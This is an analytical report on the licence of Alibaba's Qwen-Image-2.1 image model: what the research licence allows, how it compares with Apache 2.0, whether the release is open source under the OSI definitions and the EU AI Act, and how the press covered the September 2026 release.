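The 2023 licence defines "Non-Commercial" as "for research or evaluation purposes only". The definition depends on what the user is doing, regardless of who the user is or whether anyone pays, so a large company can qualify while it tests the model.

Private use is harder to classify, since the definition seems to leave out people who make images for fun. Section 9 of both the 2023 and 2024 licences requires a separate licence for any use "not expressly agreed to" in the agreement, so on a strict reading, a hobbyist needs Alibaba's permission.

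A court might read the licence more generously. Article 498 of China's Civil Code requires judges to give standard terms their ordinary meaning and, if two readings remain, to prefer the one less favourable to the party that supplied the terms. Most people would call a hobby non-commercial. But a court has less room to apply the ordinary meaning when the licence expressly defines the term, so the hobbyist could still lose. Alibaba has little reason to bring such a case, since it loses few sales to hobbyists who use the model at home.

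The licence for FLUX.1-dev, an image model from the German company Black Forest Labs, has a clearer rule on hobby use than the Qwen Research License. It lists private entertainment and hobby projects as non-commercial, as long as the user receives no direct or indirect payment from the model or its output.

The 2023 licence doesn't define "research" or "evaluation". A company might claim that its laboratory's work on next year's product is non-commercial because it is research in the everyday sense. Alibaba could reply that the 2.1 licence forbids use for "any commercial purpose". That ban probably applies even when the work is also research.

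### The grant in section 2

The 2.1 licence allows people to use, reproduce, distribute and modify the model "FOR NON-COMMERCIAL PURPOSES ONLY". The 2023 licence uses the same phrase and describes the permission as non-exclusive, worldwide, non-transferable and royalty-free.

"Non-exclusive" means Alibaba can give the same rights to others or sell them broader ones. "Non-transferable" means a user can't pass the permission on. If a university group fine-tunes the model and then founds a company to sell the result, the company does not inherit the group's permission. It can accept the agreement as a new user, but that gives it only non-commercial rights, which don't allow it to sell the product.

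The 2023 grant omits the words "perpetual" and "irrevocable", which appear in the Apache 2.0 grant. The licence also gives no right to sublicense, so a person who receives a copy gets permission from Alibaba by accepting the agreement, not from whoever supplied the copy.

The permission covers Alibaba Cloud's "intellectual property or other rights" in what it supplies, which is broad enough to include patents. A researcher therefore probably needs no separate patent licence. The permission does not give businesses patent rights for commercial work.

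### The ban on commercial use

The 2.1 licence forbids commercial use "without obtaining a separate commercial license from us". The 2023 version was less strict, requiring only that commercial users "request a license from Us".

The new sentence makes clear that a company that has sent Alibaba a request and heard nothing has no commercial rights. A careless reader of the older sentence might have thought that the company could use the model while it waited. That was probably never right, since the grant covered only non-commercial purposes.

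The ban on commercial use has no exception for charities. If a charity sells calendars made with the model to pay for a village hall, that is commercial use in the ordinary sense, even if nobody takes a profit. The charity might dispute this, but making calendars to sell is hardly research or evaluation, so it would still not meet the 2023 definition.

### Sharing copies and altered versions

Section 3 of the 2023 licence lets people share the model, altered or not, on these conditions:

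- Recipients must get a copy of the agreement.
- Altered files must carry a prominent notice that someone has changed them.
- A text file called "Notice" must contain a set sentence naming the licence and the copyright owner.

In the 2024 version, the sentence names Alibaba Cloud as the copyright owner, and the whole file is 109 bytes long.

These conditions are close to those in Apache 2.0, and Section 3 copies Apache 2.0 almost word for word where it lets people put their own terms on their modifications. But here that permission applies only if the person's use and distribution otherwise comply with the agreement, which under the research licence means staying non-commercial. A developer who fine-tunes Qwen-Image-2.1 can add terms to the new work, but can't give anyone commercial rights in the underlying weights. MadeAgents made this mistake with its Qwen2.5-3B derivative, as Nekuromento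 pointed out.

The 2024 licence opens this section differently, with the same first words as the Qwen License that Alibaba Cloud released the same week for its 72-billion-parameter model. That licence allows people to make the model available "as part of a product or service". Even if the research licence also contains this phrase, it doesn't permit running a business on the model, because section 2 limits the whole permission to non-commercial purposes. A university could offer a free demonstration to other researchers, but a company could not charge for one.

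Anyone who shares the model must also comply with export controls. The 2023 licence mentions those of China, the United States and other countries.

### Using the model or its pictures to build another model

The 2023 research licence, like the Tongyi Qianwen License, bans using the model or its output to improve language models not built on Qwen. In September 2024, Alibaba replaced that ban in its commercial licence with a requirement to display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen". It probably made the same change to the research licence, since the two agreements share so much text. If so, a laboratory that trains a model and keeps it on its own servers would not have to display either phrase.

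If Qwen-Image-2.1 has the 2023 version of the licence, a developer would be free to train another image generator on its pictures, because that version's ban covers only language models. The ban could still apply to a model that answers questions about pictures, since many of these are language models with a visual component attached. The 2024 rule covers any "AI model", including image generators, but requires only credit.

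Neither rule expands the rights granted in section 2. A company that gives proper credit by adding "Built with Qwen" to a paid product still needs a commercial licence.

### Who owns a modified model

Under both older licences, users own the derivatives and modifications they make if they comply with the agreement. Alibaba keeps its rights in the original and in derivatives it makes or commissions.

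A student who fine-tunes Qwen-Image-2.1 to draw medical diagrams owns the modifications and can stop others from copying them, to the extent that the law protects them. But the fine-tuned model still contains Alibaba's weights, so a hospital supplier that wants to sell it needs permission from both the student and Alibaba.

A student who breaks the agreement also can no longer rely on this clause to claim ownership of the new work, although local copyright law might still protect it.

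Users get no general right to use Alibaba's trademarks. They may use the names only as needed for notices and to describe the model, so a student can write "fine-tuned from Qwen-Image-2.1" but cannot call the result an official Qwen product.

### Termination, liability and governing law

Like the Tongyi Qianwen License, the 2023 research licence lets Alibaba end the agreement after any breach, and the user must then delete the model. Alibaba need not give a warning or time to fix the problem. But the 2023 text gives Alibaba no right to end the agreement with a user who has not breached it. That is better for users than the licence for CogVideoX, a video model from Zhipu AI, which makes the permission "revocable", according to the copy in ScanCode LicenseDB's *The CogVideoX License*.

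Both older research licences also contain the lawsuit clause, which ends all of a user's rights if the user sues anyone for infringement over the model or its output.

Alibaba supplies the model "as is" and accepts no liability for damage. The 2023 licence also requires users to defend Alibaba against other people's claims over their use or distribution of the model. A student who shares a fine-tuned version could in theory have to pay Alibaba's legal costs if a photographer sued the company over that version.

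This licence, too, is governed by Chinese law and sends disputes to the courts of Hangzhou. Both older licences also exclude the United Nations convention on international sales of goods, which might otherwise supply default rules for a contract between parties in different countries. The choice of court is inconvenient for Alibaba as well, because if it won a contract case in Hangzhou against a designer in Lisbon, it would probably have to ask a Portuguese court to enforce the judgment.

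### What changed after 2024

Two differences from the older research licences are clear. Businesses must now obtain a commercial licence, whereas under both older licences they had to "request" one. The contact has also changed. Cornelißen reports that businesses apply by email to Hangzhou Tongyi Laboratory, while the notice for the 2024 licence names Alibaba Cloud.

The new contact is an improvement for applicants, because the 2023 licence required businesses to request a licence but gave no address. Hugging Face user radames asked in *Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct License* how to request permission to use Qwen's vision models commercially.

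The change may also affect who grants the rights. The 2023 licence defines "We" as Alibaba Cloud. If the 2.1 licence defines "We" as Hangzhou Tongyi Laboratory, a company with an older Alibaba Cloud agreement can't assume that agreement covers Qwen-Image-2.1. The laboratory may also only handle requests for another Alibaba company. An applicant should ask which company will sign the licence and whether that company owns the rights.

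Alibaba must also have either adapted the licence's definitions for Qwen-Image-2.1 or left a gap in them. The 2023 licence defines the licensed models as "large language models", together with their weights and code. Read literally, this definition would cover Qwen-Image-2.1's text encoder more easily than the component that generates the image.

### Does the limit apply to the pictures?

The ban in section 2 applies to use of "the Materials", which in the 2023 licence means Alibaba's models, code and documentation. This definition does not include pictures. The rule on training other models covers the materials "or any output therefrom", and the lawsuit clause and the disclaimer of warranty also cover both. Mentioning output would be unnecessary if "Materials" already included it. After termination, a user must delete only the materials, so they could keep the pictures.

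The ban therefore most likely applies to running the model, and not to what happens to a picture afterwards.

This doesn't help a designer who sets out to make a poster to sell. She breaks the licence as soon as she types the description, because she is already using the model for a commercial purpose, even if the poster never sells.

The distinction matters more when a picture's purpose changes later. Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 pictures of street signs to study how well the model draws lettering. A year later, a publisher offers €200 to put one on a book cover. The sale seems to be allowed, because the researcher used the model for research and selling an existing file doesn't use it again. But if the publisher wants a brighter sky, the researcher would break the licence by running the model again to change it.

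Repeated sales would weaken the researcher's position. If they sold 50 of the pictures through a stock photo site, Alibaba could argue that the study was a pretext. Dated notes showing what the study tested would help rebut that.

The publisher is in a stronger position than the researcher. The 2023 licence defines "you" as someone who exercises the rights it grants or uses the materials, and the publisher has done neither. Alibaba would probably need rights in the picture itself to stop the book, and it claims none in either older licence.

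Alibaba would have a weak argument if it claimed that a picture is a derivative of the model and so falls under the rules for derivatives, because the picture contains none of the weights. Black Forest Labs states in its licence for FLUX.1-dev that outputs are not derivatives. The CogVideoX licence gives users the intellectual property in what they generate, as far as local law permits, but still requires them to register before using the model commercially.

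Neither the 2023 licence nor the ownership clause of the 2024 version contains such a statement about output. If Alibaba added one to the 2.1 licence, it would override the reasoning from the older texts.

### Six cases

The licence allows a doctoral student to publish results made with the model, including pictures in a thesis or journal article, because the student is doing research. This is true even if the journal charges for access. A student who also publishes a fine-tuned version of the model must include the agreement and the notices with it. Industry funding makes the answer less certain. If a sponsor wants the model's pictures for its next catalogue, the student is working for a commercial purpose, whatever the thesis is about.

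The licence also allows a company to test the model internally, because the 2023 definition includes evaluation and does not exclude companies. An agency could run last year's client briefs through Qwen-Image-2.1 and compare the results with those from its current tool. The 2023 text sets no time limit on testing.

The permission ends when testing becomes ordinary work. If the marketing department starts using the model to make pictures for the company's internal presentations, it is no longer evaluating the model. No customer pays for those slides, but making them is part of running a business, so the company would need a licence under the 2023 definition. Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max, by contrast, exempts internal use. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* makes a similar distinction between testing and daily work explicit by limiting the company's free models to "non-commercial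 and non-production use".

The licence forbids a freelance designer from selling posters made with Qwen-Image-2.1 unless she has a commercial licence, whether she sells prints at a market or charges a client by the hour. She would also break the licence if she used the model only for rough sketches and drew the final poster by hand, since the sketches are part of a paid job. Her customers can probably keep their posters, but she may still have a problem with a client, because many design contracts require the designer to promise that she had the right to use her tools.

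**A start-up hosts the model for paying users.** The licence forbids this as well. The start-up runs the weights on its own servers to earn money, so it needs permission even if every customer is a university researcher. The same applies if access is free and paid for by advertising.

**A hobbyist shares a free LoRA.** It is unclear whether the licence permits this. Training the LoRA requires running the model, which the 2023 definition covers only if the training counts as research or evaluation. A hobbyist testing how few pictures it takes to teach the model a watercolour style has a fair claim to be doing research, but the claim is weaker for one who wants portraits of a favourite film character.

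If the training is allowed, the hobbyist should also be allowed to give the LoRA file away, provided that they include the agreement and the notices. A LoRA is arguably not a derivative, because the file contains only new numbers, but a hobbyist who follows the rules for derivatives does not have to settle that question. If the 2024 credit rule applies, the LoRA's page should also display "Built with Qwen". Charging for downloads would make the use commercial.

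People already share altered versions of the model openly. For example, *Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo-Quantized*, by abenzerps, offers compressed copies of the Turbo version in several formats under the same "qwen-research" tag. This shows what the community considers normal, but even if Alibaba tolerated such sharing, that would not amount to legal permission.

Whether a lab may train its own model on the images depends on the lab and on who made the pictures. A university lab that generates 100,000 pictures to study how models learn from artificial data is doing research. The 2024 rule would let it publish the resulting model if it credits Qwen. The 2023 rule would also let it train an image model, but not a language model unrelated to Qwen.

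A company that uses Qwen-Image-2.1 to generate pictures for training a product needs a commercial licence, because generating them is already a commercial use of the model. The separate rules on training don't change this requirement.

The licence is least clear about a company that downloads pictures someone else has made with the model and published. If the company has never used the model itself, it doesn't seem to count as "you" under the 2023 definition, so neither the commercial ban nor the credit rule would bind it. Alibaba would have stronger grounds for complaint if the company had asked a university to make the pictures, because the university would then be running the model for the company's commercial purpose.

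### Comparison with Apache 2.0

The years in the middle column show which version of the research licence supports each entry. "2.1" means the licence published with Qwen-Image-2.1.

| Question | Qwen Research License | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and evaluation | Allowed (2.1 grant, 2023 definition) | Allowed |
| Private hobby use | Unclear (2023) | Allowed |
| Commercial use, including paid hosting | Forbidden without a separate licence (2.1) | Allowed |
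| Sale of a picture made for research | Probably allowed (2023) | Allowed |
| Sharing altered weights | Non-commercial only (2.1), with the agreement and notices (2023) | Allowed for any purpose, with the licence and notices |
| Training another model on the output | Banned for language models not built on Qwen (2023), probably replaced by a duty to credit Qwen (2024) | No special condition |
| Ownership of modifications | The user's, if the user complies (2023, 2024) | The user keeps any rights in them |
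| Patents | Probably covered, for non-commercial use only (2023) | Express licence for any use |
| Effect of suing over the model | All rights end, whatever right the user sues over (2023, 2024) | Only the patent licence ends, and only after a patent claim |
| Termination | After any breach, with a duty to delete the model (2023) | Irrevocable, with no duty to delete |
| Duty to defend the licensor | Covers claims from the user's use or distribution (2023) | Only for users who offer their own warranty or support |
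| Law and courts | China, courts of Hangzhou (2023, 2024) | Not specified |

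## Whether the release counts as open source, by definition and under EU law

Qwen-Image-2.1 is not open source under either of the Open Source Initiative's two definitions, because its licence bans commercial use without separate permission. The ban also almost certainly disqualifies it from an exemption in the EU's AI Act. Losing the exemption means more paperwork for Alibaba but gives people who download the model no new rights.

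### The Open Source Definition

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* sets ten criteria for software licences. Criterion 6 forbids a licence from restricting use in any "field of endeavor", and business is one of its examples. The Qwen Research License fails this criterion because it allows only research use. It also fails criterion 1, which requires a licence to let anyone sell the software as part of a larger collection. A company would need Alibaba's permission to include Qwen-Image-2.1 in a bundle of image tools it sells.

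It is less clear whether the licence fails criterion 5, which forbids discrimination against persons or groups. Businesses lose most under the research licence, but it probably does not discriminate against them, because it restricts what users do with the model and a company may test it just as a university may. However, under the Initiative's notes on criterion 5, a licence may warn people about export controls but may not incorporate them. Alibaba's 2023 research licence requires users to comply with such controls, so the new licence may conflict with criterion 5 if it repeats that clause.

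The research licence comes closer to meeting the requirement on modified versions. *The Open Source Definition* requires a licence to let people distribute these under the same terms as the original, and the research licence allows that for non-commercial purposes. But a licence has to meet all ten criteria, so TechNode's "open-source" label is wrong under the formal definition as well as in the everyday sense.

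### The Open Source AI Definition

The older definition assumes that a program has source code, which a programmer can read and edit. Weights are harder to work with, because nobody can tell from billions of numbers how a developer produced them. The Initiative therefore published a separate definition for AI in October 2024. As InfoQ (2024) reported, people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and the developer must supply three components:

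- the parameters, under terms the Initiative approves
- the complete code for processing the data and training the model
- "data information", a detailed account of the training data

All Things Open explains that the data information must enable a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This information includes lists of all the publicly available training data and of the data that third parties can supply. The developer need not publish the data itself, since doing so could break copyright law and requiring publication would rule out models trained on private medical records. The FAQ for the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* says the definition makes full reproduction possible without requiring it.

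Weights alone do not make a model open source, even under a permissive licence. The Open Source Initiative reserves the term "Open Source weights" for weights that come with the data information and the code used to derive them. It does not require a licence, because parameters may be "free by their nature". But even if copyright did not protect the weights of Qwen-Image-2.1, they would not qualify, because the data information is missing.

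Even the Apache-licensed Qwen-Image falls short of this definition because, as VentureBeat noted, Alibaba kept its training data secret. Alibaba then dropped the permission for commercial use in the licence for Qwen-Image-2.1.

### What researchers gain from restricted weights

A researcher might reasonably think these definitions undervalue the release. Someone with the weights can examine the model's internal workings, which a customer of a hosted API cannot. Unsloth, for example, measured how sensitive each table of numbers in Qwen-Image-2.1 was to compression before making a smaller version of the model. Downloaded weights also stay the same, so a laboratory can repeat an experiment years later, whereas the owner of a hosted model can change or withdraw it.

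Published tests of the model are weaker evidence for this view, because researchers can compare the images that models produce without having the weights. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing*, a benchmark paper from October 2026, tested Qwen-Image-2.1 within weeks of its release, but it also tested Qwen-Image-2.0, whose weights Alibaba never released.

The licence also discourages some useful inspection. Suppose an insurer pays an auditing firm to check whether the model draws nurses only as women. The audit looks like evaluation, which the 2023 research licence allows, but the firm is paid, and the new licence bans "any commercial purpose". A careful firm would ask Alibaba first, which is awkward if the audit might embarrass Alibaba. The weights are still valuable for research, though a photographer can't easily use them to find out whether Alibaba trained the model on her work.

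### The exemption in the AI Act

The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A provider is usually the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-source models from two documentation duties, and Article 54(6) exempts them from appointing a representative.

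| Provider's duty | Does it apply to an exempt open-source model? |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No |
| Give documentation to companies that build the model into their AI systems | No |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | No |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes |

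To qualify under Article 53(2), a model needs a free and open-source licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must publish the model's parameters, including its weights, and information on its architecture and use. Models with "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models, do not qualify. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.

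The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that the provider must not charge for access or otherwise monetise the model. A model must meet all of these conditions to qualify for the exemption, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains.

The EU AI Act requires less information about training data than the Open Source Initiative's AI definition does. An Apache-licensed model can qualify for the Act's open-source exemption without the detailed data information that the definition requires, although its provider must still publish a summary of the training content.

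The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but apparently did not change these conditions. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026 and labels passages that the Omnibus changed. It labels none in this article and still refers readers to the guidelines.

### Why a research licence does not qualify

Under the guidelines, a licence does not qualify if, for example, it allows only "non-commercial or research-only use". Slaughter and May, a London law firm, reads them the same way. The Commission also considers a model monetised if its provider allows free academic use but charges for commercial use. If Alibaba charges for its commercial licences, Qwen-Image-2.1 probably fails on this ground too.

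Alibaba would have only a weak argument that allowing access, use, modification and distribution for research satisfies Article 53(2), because the article also requires the licence to be "free and open-source". Recital 102, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, also says users should be able to "freely" use and redistribute the model.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*, so Alibaba would take a risk by relying on a different reading.

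Some of Alibaba's more generous licences would fail because the guidelines also rule out thresholds based on user numbers, like the one in the Qwen License, and separate commercial licences for particular uses, like the one for Qwen3.8-Max.

A month before releasing Qwen-Image-2.1, Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a language model with 125 billion parameters that previews the design of Qwen4. Constantin (2026) reported in the Next Web article *Qwen4’s architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* that the model's licence might not qualify for the EU exemption. Qwen tags that licence "qwen-community-1.0", so the terms of Qwen-Image-2.1 cannot be inferred from it. The answer is clearer for the image model, because a ban on commercial use is among the Commission's examples of disqualifying terms.

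### Is Qwen-Image-2.1 a general-purpose model?

The exemption matters only if the duties apply to Qwen-Image-2.1. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Commission includes image models because they can produce many kinds of visual content, though it accepts that they usually have a narrower range than language models.

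A model that does only one narrow job, such as enlarging images or filling in damaged parts, is outside the rules even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen-Image-2.1 is unlikely to qualify for this exception, since it makes pictures from scratch and edits them in many ways. Zhao and colleagues described its predecessor, Qwen-Image-2.0, as a foundation for "general-purpose image generation systems". That phrase has no legal force, but it would make it awkward for Alibaba to argue that the newer model is narrow.

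Alibaba does not seem to have published how much computation it used. Qwen's page for the Turbo version has no section on training data or computation. There may be no technical report for version 2.1 either, since *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* cites the same reference for 2.0 and 2.1.

The guidelines do allow a rough estimate. One way to calculate training computation is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission's example is an image model with 1 billion parameters, whose developer used 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, a type of data-centre chip. It assumes a top speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and 50% utilisation:

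200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 ≈ 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP

On these assumptions, a thousand A100s would reach the threshold in about eight days, which is a small job for a company of Alibaba's size. The visual component of Qwen-Image-2.1 is also seven times as large as the model in the example. Training computation typically grows in proportion to both parameters and training examples, so training it on the same amount of data would take about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. It would stay below the threshold only if it were trained on less than about a seventh as much data. The comparison is rough because models process images at different sizes and compress them differently.

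The text encoder could add more computation, since the guidelines put even a language model with 600 million parameters at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. It is less clear whether that earlier training counts. The guidelines include the computation used to train weights that a developer reuses, but the passage that does so is about the cumulative total used to identify models with systemic risk.

Qwen-Image-2.1 is therefore probably a general-purpose model, but the published information is not enough to confirm this. A model below the threshold can also qualify as one if it is unusually versatile. Qwen-Image-2.1 is much less likely to be classed as posing systemic risk, because reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 18.5 million A100 hours on the same assumptions.

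Alibaba could not easily avoid the rules by calling the release research. The Act excludes models used for research before they are placed on the market, but the Commission considers a model placed on the market when it is first uploaded to a public repository for download in the EU, even if it is free. The provider is the company that developed and uploaded the model, wherever it is based. The release must also be part of a commercial activity, which it seems to be, since Alibaba is a business that offers commercial licences for the same weights.

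### What Alibaba and other developers would have to do

If Qwen-Image-2.1 is a general-purpose model, Alibaba has all five duties in the table. The technical documentation must cover the training process, including the computation and energy used. If the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, requests the documentation, Alibaba must provide it. The AI Office could therefore learn whether the model passes the threshold, but the public might not, because the Act protects trade secrets.

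Losing the exemption would put Alibaba in breach of the law only if it failed to carry out the duties that then apply. Since 2 August 2026, seven weeks before the release, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to withdraw a model from the market.

The extra burden is probably small for Alibaba. Under the guidelines, models available only through paid hosting do not qualify for the exemption, so if Alibaba sells Qwen-Image-3.0 to customers in the EU, it already needs a representative and similar documentation for that model. Alibaba released the first Qwen-Image on 4 August 2025, two days after the duties began to apply and too late for the extended 2027 deadline for older models, but that model's Apache licence meets the licence condition for the exemption.

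Most people who fine-tune Qwen-Image-2.1 will not take on these duties. The Commission normally treats them as providers only if they use more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If they can't find out or estimate how much that was, the limit is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 62,000 A100 hours on the Commission's assumptions. A studio training a LoRA on one graphics card would use far less. A company that did pass the limit would have to document only its own changes.

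## How the press and developers responded in September 2026

Journalists differed in how much attention they gave the licence on Qwen-Image-2.1. A German site made the loss of Apache 2.0 its main point and a French one put it in the headline, while several Chinese outlets and TechNode simply called the model open source. There is much less evidence of what developers thought, and the available adoption figures don't show their views.

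### Reports that mentioned the terms

The press reported the research licence on the day of the release. The website gen-ai.news summarised a report by The Decoder at 16:10 UTC on 20 September, about three hours after the first Chinese stories. The summary called the model "open-weight", said its licence did not permit commercial use "by default", and advised developers to read the terms before using the model in any project that earns money.

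The gen-ai.news summary describes the terms accurately but omits the change. It calls the arrangement common for open-weight releases from large technology companies, without mentioning that Alibaba had until then released its downloadable Qwen image models under Apache 2.0, which allows any use. Similar restrictions do exist elsewhere. *Open Source Image Models* (2026), a comparison published in August by invideo, which sells AI video tools, lists a version of the image model Ideogram 4 as research only.

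A day later, Cornelißen made the change the main point of an article on KIberblick, a German site about AI, with a headline that translates as "Licence beats benchmark". Cornelißen called Qwen-Image-2.1 a strong image model that people are not allowed to use. That overstates the ban, though the article later says that research and evaluation are still allowed. A table in the article shows whether each of three new models can be used in a product. The entry for Qwen-Image-2.1 is "nein, ohne Zusatzlizenz" (no, not without an additional licence).

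Cornelißen also argued that the more attention one of the three models was getting, the less useful it was to most teams, and ranked China Telecom's little-noticed Xing4.0 first because of its Apache licence. This ranking is sensible for KIberblick's readers, who include product owners who have to know what they can ship. But it doesn't help anyone who needs to generate images, because Xing4.0 is a language model for coding and other tasks. Cornelißen suggested the older Qwen image models for that purpose, but admitted that they are weaker.

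The French developers' site Developpez.com mentioned "un changement de licence" (a licence change) in its headline, after the model's light architecture and transparent images. The summary of *Alibaba Cloud lance Qwen-Image-2.1, un modèle IA de génération d'images* says that "certains observateurs" (some observers) had noticed the replacement of Apache 2.0, but doesn't name them. They may have been developers or other journalists, so the phrase is weak evidence of a wider reaction.

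### Reports that called the model open source

The first reports in China appeared within about an hour of each other on the evening of 20 September, and all of them used the word 开源, "open source". *阿里千问开源 Qwen-Image-2.1 图像模型* (2026), from the technology news site IT之家, reported Alibaba's announcement of an "open-source image model" that balances quality, speed and cost of use. *沐曦股份完成对Qwen-Image-2.1模型的适配*, a short item from 钛媒体 (TMTPost), said the Qwen team had "officially" open-sourced it.

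Both outlets were reporting Alibaba's announcement, so the label 开源 ("open source") probably came from the company. Chinese technology reporters also often use the word for any model with downloadable weights. A Chinese developer who knows this may not take it as a promise that commercial use is allowed, but a shop owner looking for a free tool easily could.

The AI publication 机器之心 ("Machine Heart") claimed in the headline of its article *拿下开源生图第一，千问Qwen-Image-2.1把生图卷出新高度* (2026) that the model had taken first place among open-source image generators. The introduction describes how designers still have to cut out figures, correct lettering and move products around before they can hand in an AI picture. Most people who do that work are paid for it, so the research licence requires them to get permission before using the model.

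The claim to first place also depends on which models are compared. Businesses could freely use Qwen-Image-2512, which had led the open models on Alibaba's own test platform in late 2025. A business that chose the top-ranked model in September 2026 would have needed a separate licence to use it. A ranking limited to models with permissive licences would have excluded Qwen-Image-2.1.

TechNode, which covers Chinese technology in English, called Qwen-Image-2.1 "an open-source image model" on 21 September. In three short paragraphs, it credited Qwen's blog post and told readers where to download the model, but did not mention the licence. The site also used the verb "open-sources" in two other headlines that day, for coding tools from Zhipu and MiniMax, so this seems to be its usual term for such announcements. Gen-ai.news had reported the restriction almost 14 hours before TechNode published.

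Two larger Western outlets said little about the licence terms where most readers would look. heise online's *Qwen-Image-2.1* (2026), a Mastodon post of 22 September promoting the German news site's article, listed local editing, transparency and reference images, and added the hashtag #OpenSource. Hashtags mainly help people find posts, but this one wrongly suggested that the model was open source. The next day Martindale, at Tom's Hardware, correctly called the model an "open-weight contender", but the article's headline and summary concentrate on benchmarks and on running the model at home, and neither mentions the licence.

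The press had treated the licence very differently nine months earlier, when VentureBeat's *Open source Qwen-Image-2512 launches to compete with Google's Nano Banana Pro* named licensing as the area where Qwen-Image-2512 "most clearly differentiates itself". The article also cited Alibaba's test results as support for calling the model ready for production "rather than a research preview".

One likely reason for the difference is where the licence terms appear. A company that gives a model away for commercial use has good reason to say so in its announcement. A reporter who worked only from Alibaba's announcement could easily miss a restriction stated in one line of a model card.

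### The arguments over the licence

It is unclear how opinion divided on Hacker News, X, the Chinese forums, or r/StableDiffusion and r/LocalLLaMA, the Reddit forums for people who run models at home. Most of the arguments come from the September press coverage and earlier disputes over image-model licences, and neither shows how many developers held each view.

**The terms rule out use in products.** Cornelißen made this point most directly, writing that a team that had relied on Qwen-Image as its free image model can't simply upgrade. The loss is larger for companies with a reason to avoid hosted services. invideo points out that when a company runs a model itself, its descriptions and pictures never leave its own computers, which matters for products it has not yet announced. A shoe company could use Qwen-Image-2.1 to picture next year's trainers in secret, but only with a commercial licence.

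Running a model locally can also save money. At 30 seconds a picture, an RTX 3090 makes 120 pictures an hour. The hosting company fal charges $0.05 for each Qwen-Image-Layered picture, so 120 would cost $6. A freelancer who tries dozens of versions for every job would notice the difference, even after paying for electricity.

The best defence of the change is that the old models are still free and companies can still pay to use the new one. They can also test Qwen-Image-2.1 on their own hardware before paying, which the owner of a closed model would not normally allow. The strength of this defence depends on the price and on how quickly Alibaba answers, since someone with a $50 job due on Friday can't wait for a contract the way a large advertiser can.

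gen-ai.news called the model a "genuinely usable tool" for individual developers and small teams because it runs on consumer graphics cards. Hobbyists lose almost nothing in practice, although the licence's wording leaves some doubt. But many small teams exist to earn money, and the new licence covers only research use.

Hobbyists also depend on businesses, which weakens this argument. Someone with an old laptop can't run Qwen-Image-2.1 and would have to pay a hosting service a few cents a picture. Unlike hosts of the first Qwen-Image, that service needs a commercial licence. If fewer hosts offer 2.1, or if they charge more to cover any fee to Alibaba, a restriction aimed at companies will also affect people without a good graphics card.

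**Free weights are welcome on any terms.** Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen-Image-2.0 or 3.0, so a model under a research licence is a clear gain. Developing a model is expensive, and charging businesses while letting researchers use it for free is one way to fund the next one.

Compared with Qwen-Image-2512, the same licence is a clear loss. Which comparison is fairer depends on what Alibaba would otherwise have done, and nobody outside the company knows that. If the choice was between a research licence and no weights, users gained. If Alibaba would have used Apache 2.0 again under pressure from users, they gave up their only leverage by welcoming the weights on any terms. Seven months without a release make the first possibility more likely, but not certain.

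**A restrictive licence discourages people from making add-ons.** A developer, CyborgPaloma, made this point in *License...?*, a Hugging Face discussion about an image model from Tencent, another large Chinese technology company. CyborgPaloma objected to the model's licence, which did not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and complained that developers could not use the model to improve anyone else's. CyborgPaloma asked what the point was of competing with Qwen-Image when Qwen-Image was "completely open".

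Alibaba was the good example in that complaint, and its new licence exposes it to much the same criticism. CyborgPaloma also wondered whether Tencent was trying to sell API access. People could ask that about Alibaba too, since it sells its newest image model that way. But one post can't represent developers in general, and people who write such posts care more about licences than most users do. CyborgPaloma jokes in the title about becoming Hugging Face's "bridge troll" over licences.

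invideo gives some idea of what Alibaba could lose. It credits the older models with the largest collection of editing LoRAs anywhere, including one for changing the camera angle with about 205,000 downloads on Hugging Face. Alibaba has already drawn on this free work for Edit-2511, and studios that make LoRAs for paid jobs now need permission before they can contribute more for 2.1.

However, invideo attributes that success to Apache 2.0 "at near-frontier quality", and its figures can't separate the effect of the licence from that of the quality. Hobbyists made large numbers of LoRAs for FLUX.1-dev despite its non-commercial licence, because it was one of the best image models they could run at home. A good enough model can probably attract add-ons under a research licence too. The licence change is more likely to reduce add-ons from people who need to earn money from them.

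Alibaba largely can't enforce the licence against individuals. Even if Alibaba suspected a designer working at home of breaking it, the company would have to show which model she had used and then pursue a small claim.

Unlicensed hosting companies would be much easier to detect than freelancers, because they have to advertise a model by name to sell access to it. Alibaba could find them with a web search, and their price lists would be good evidence of commercial use. Hosts are probably also the users Alibaba most wants to charge, because they compete with its own API. The licence could therefore achieve most of what Alibaba wants even if nobody enforces it against freelancers, though freelancers who obey it would be at a disadvantage against those who don't.

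### Tools, compressed versions and downloads

Some toolmakers and hardware companies supported the model regardless of their views on its licence. AI chip makers benefit when popular models run on their products, and the Chinese chip maker MetaX announced on release day that it had adapted Qwen-Image-2.1 to its hardware, according to 钛媒体.

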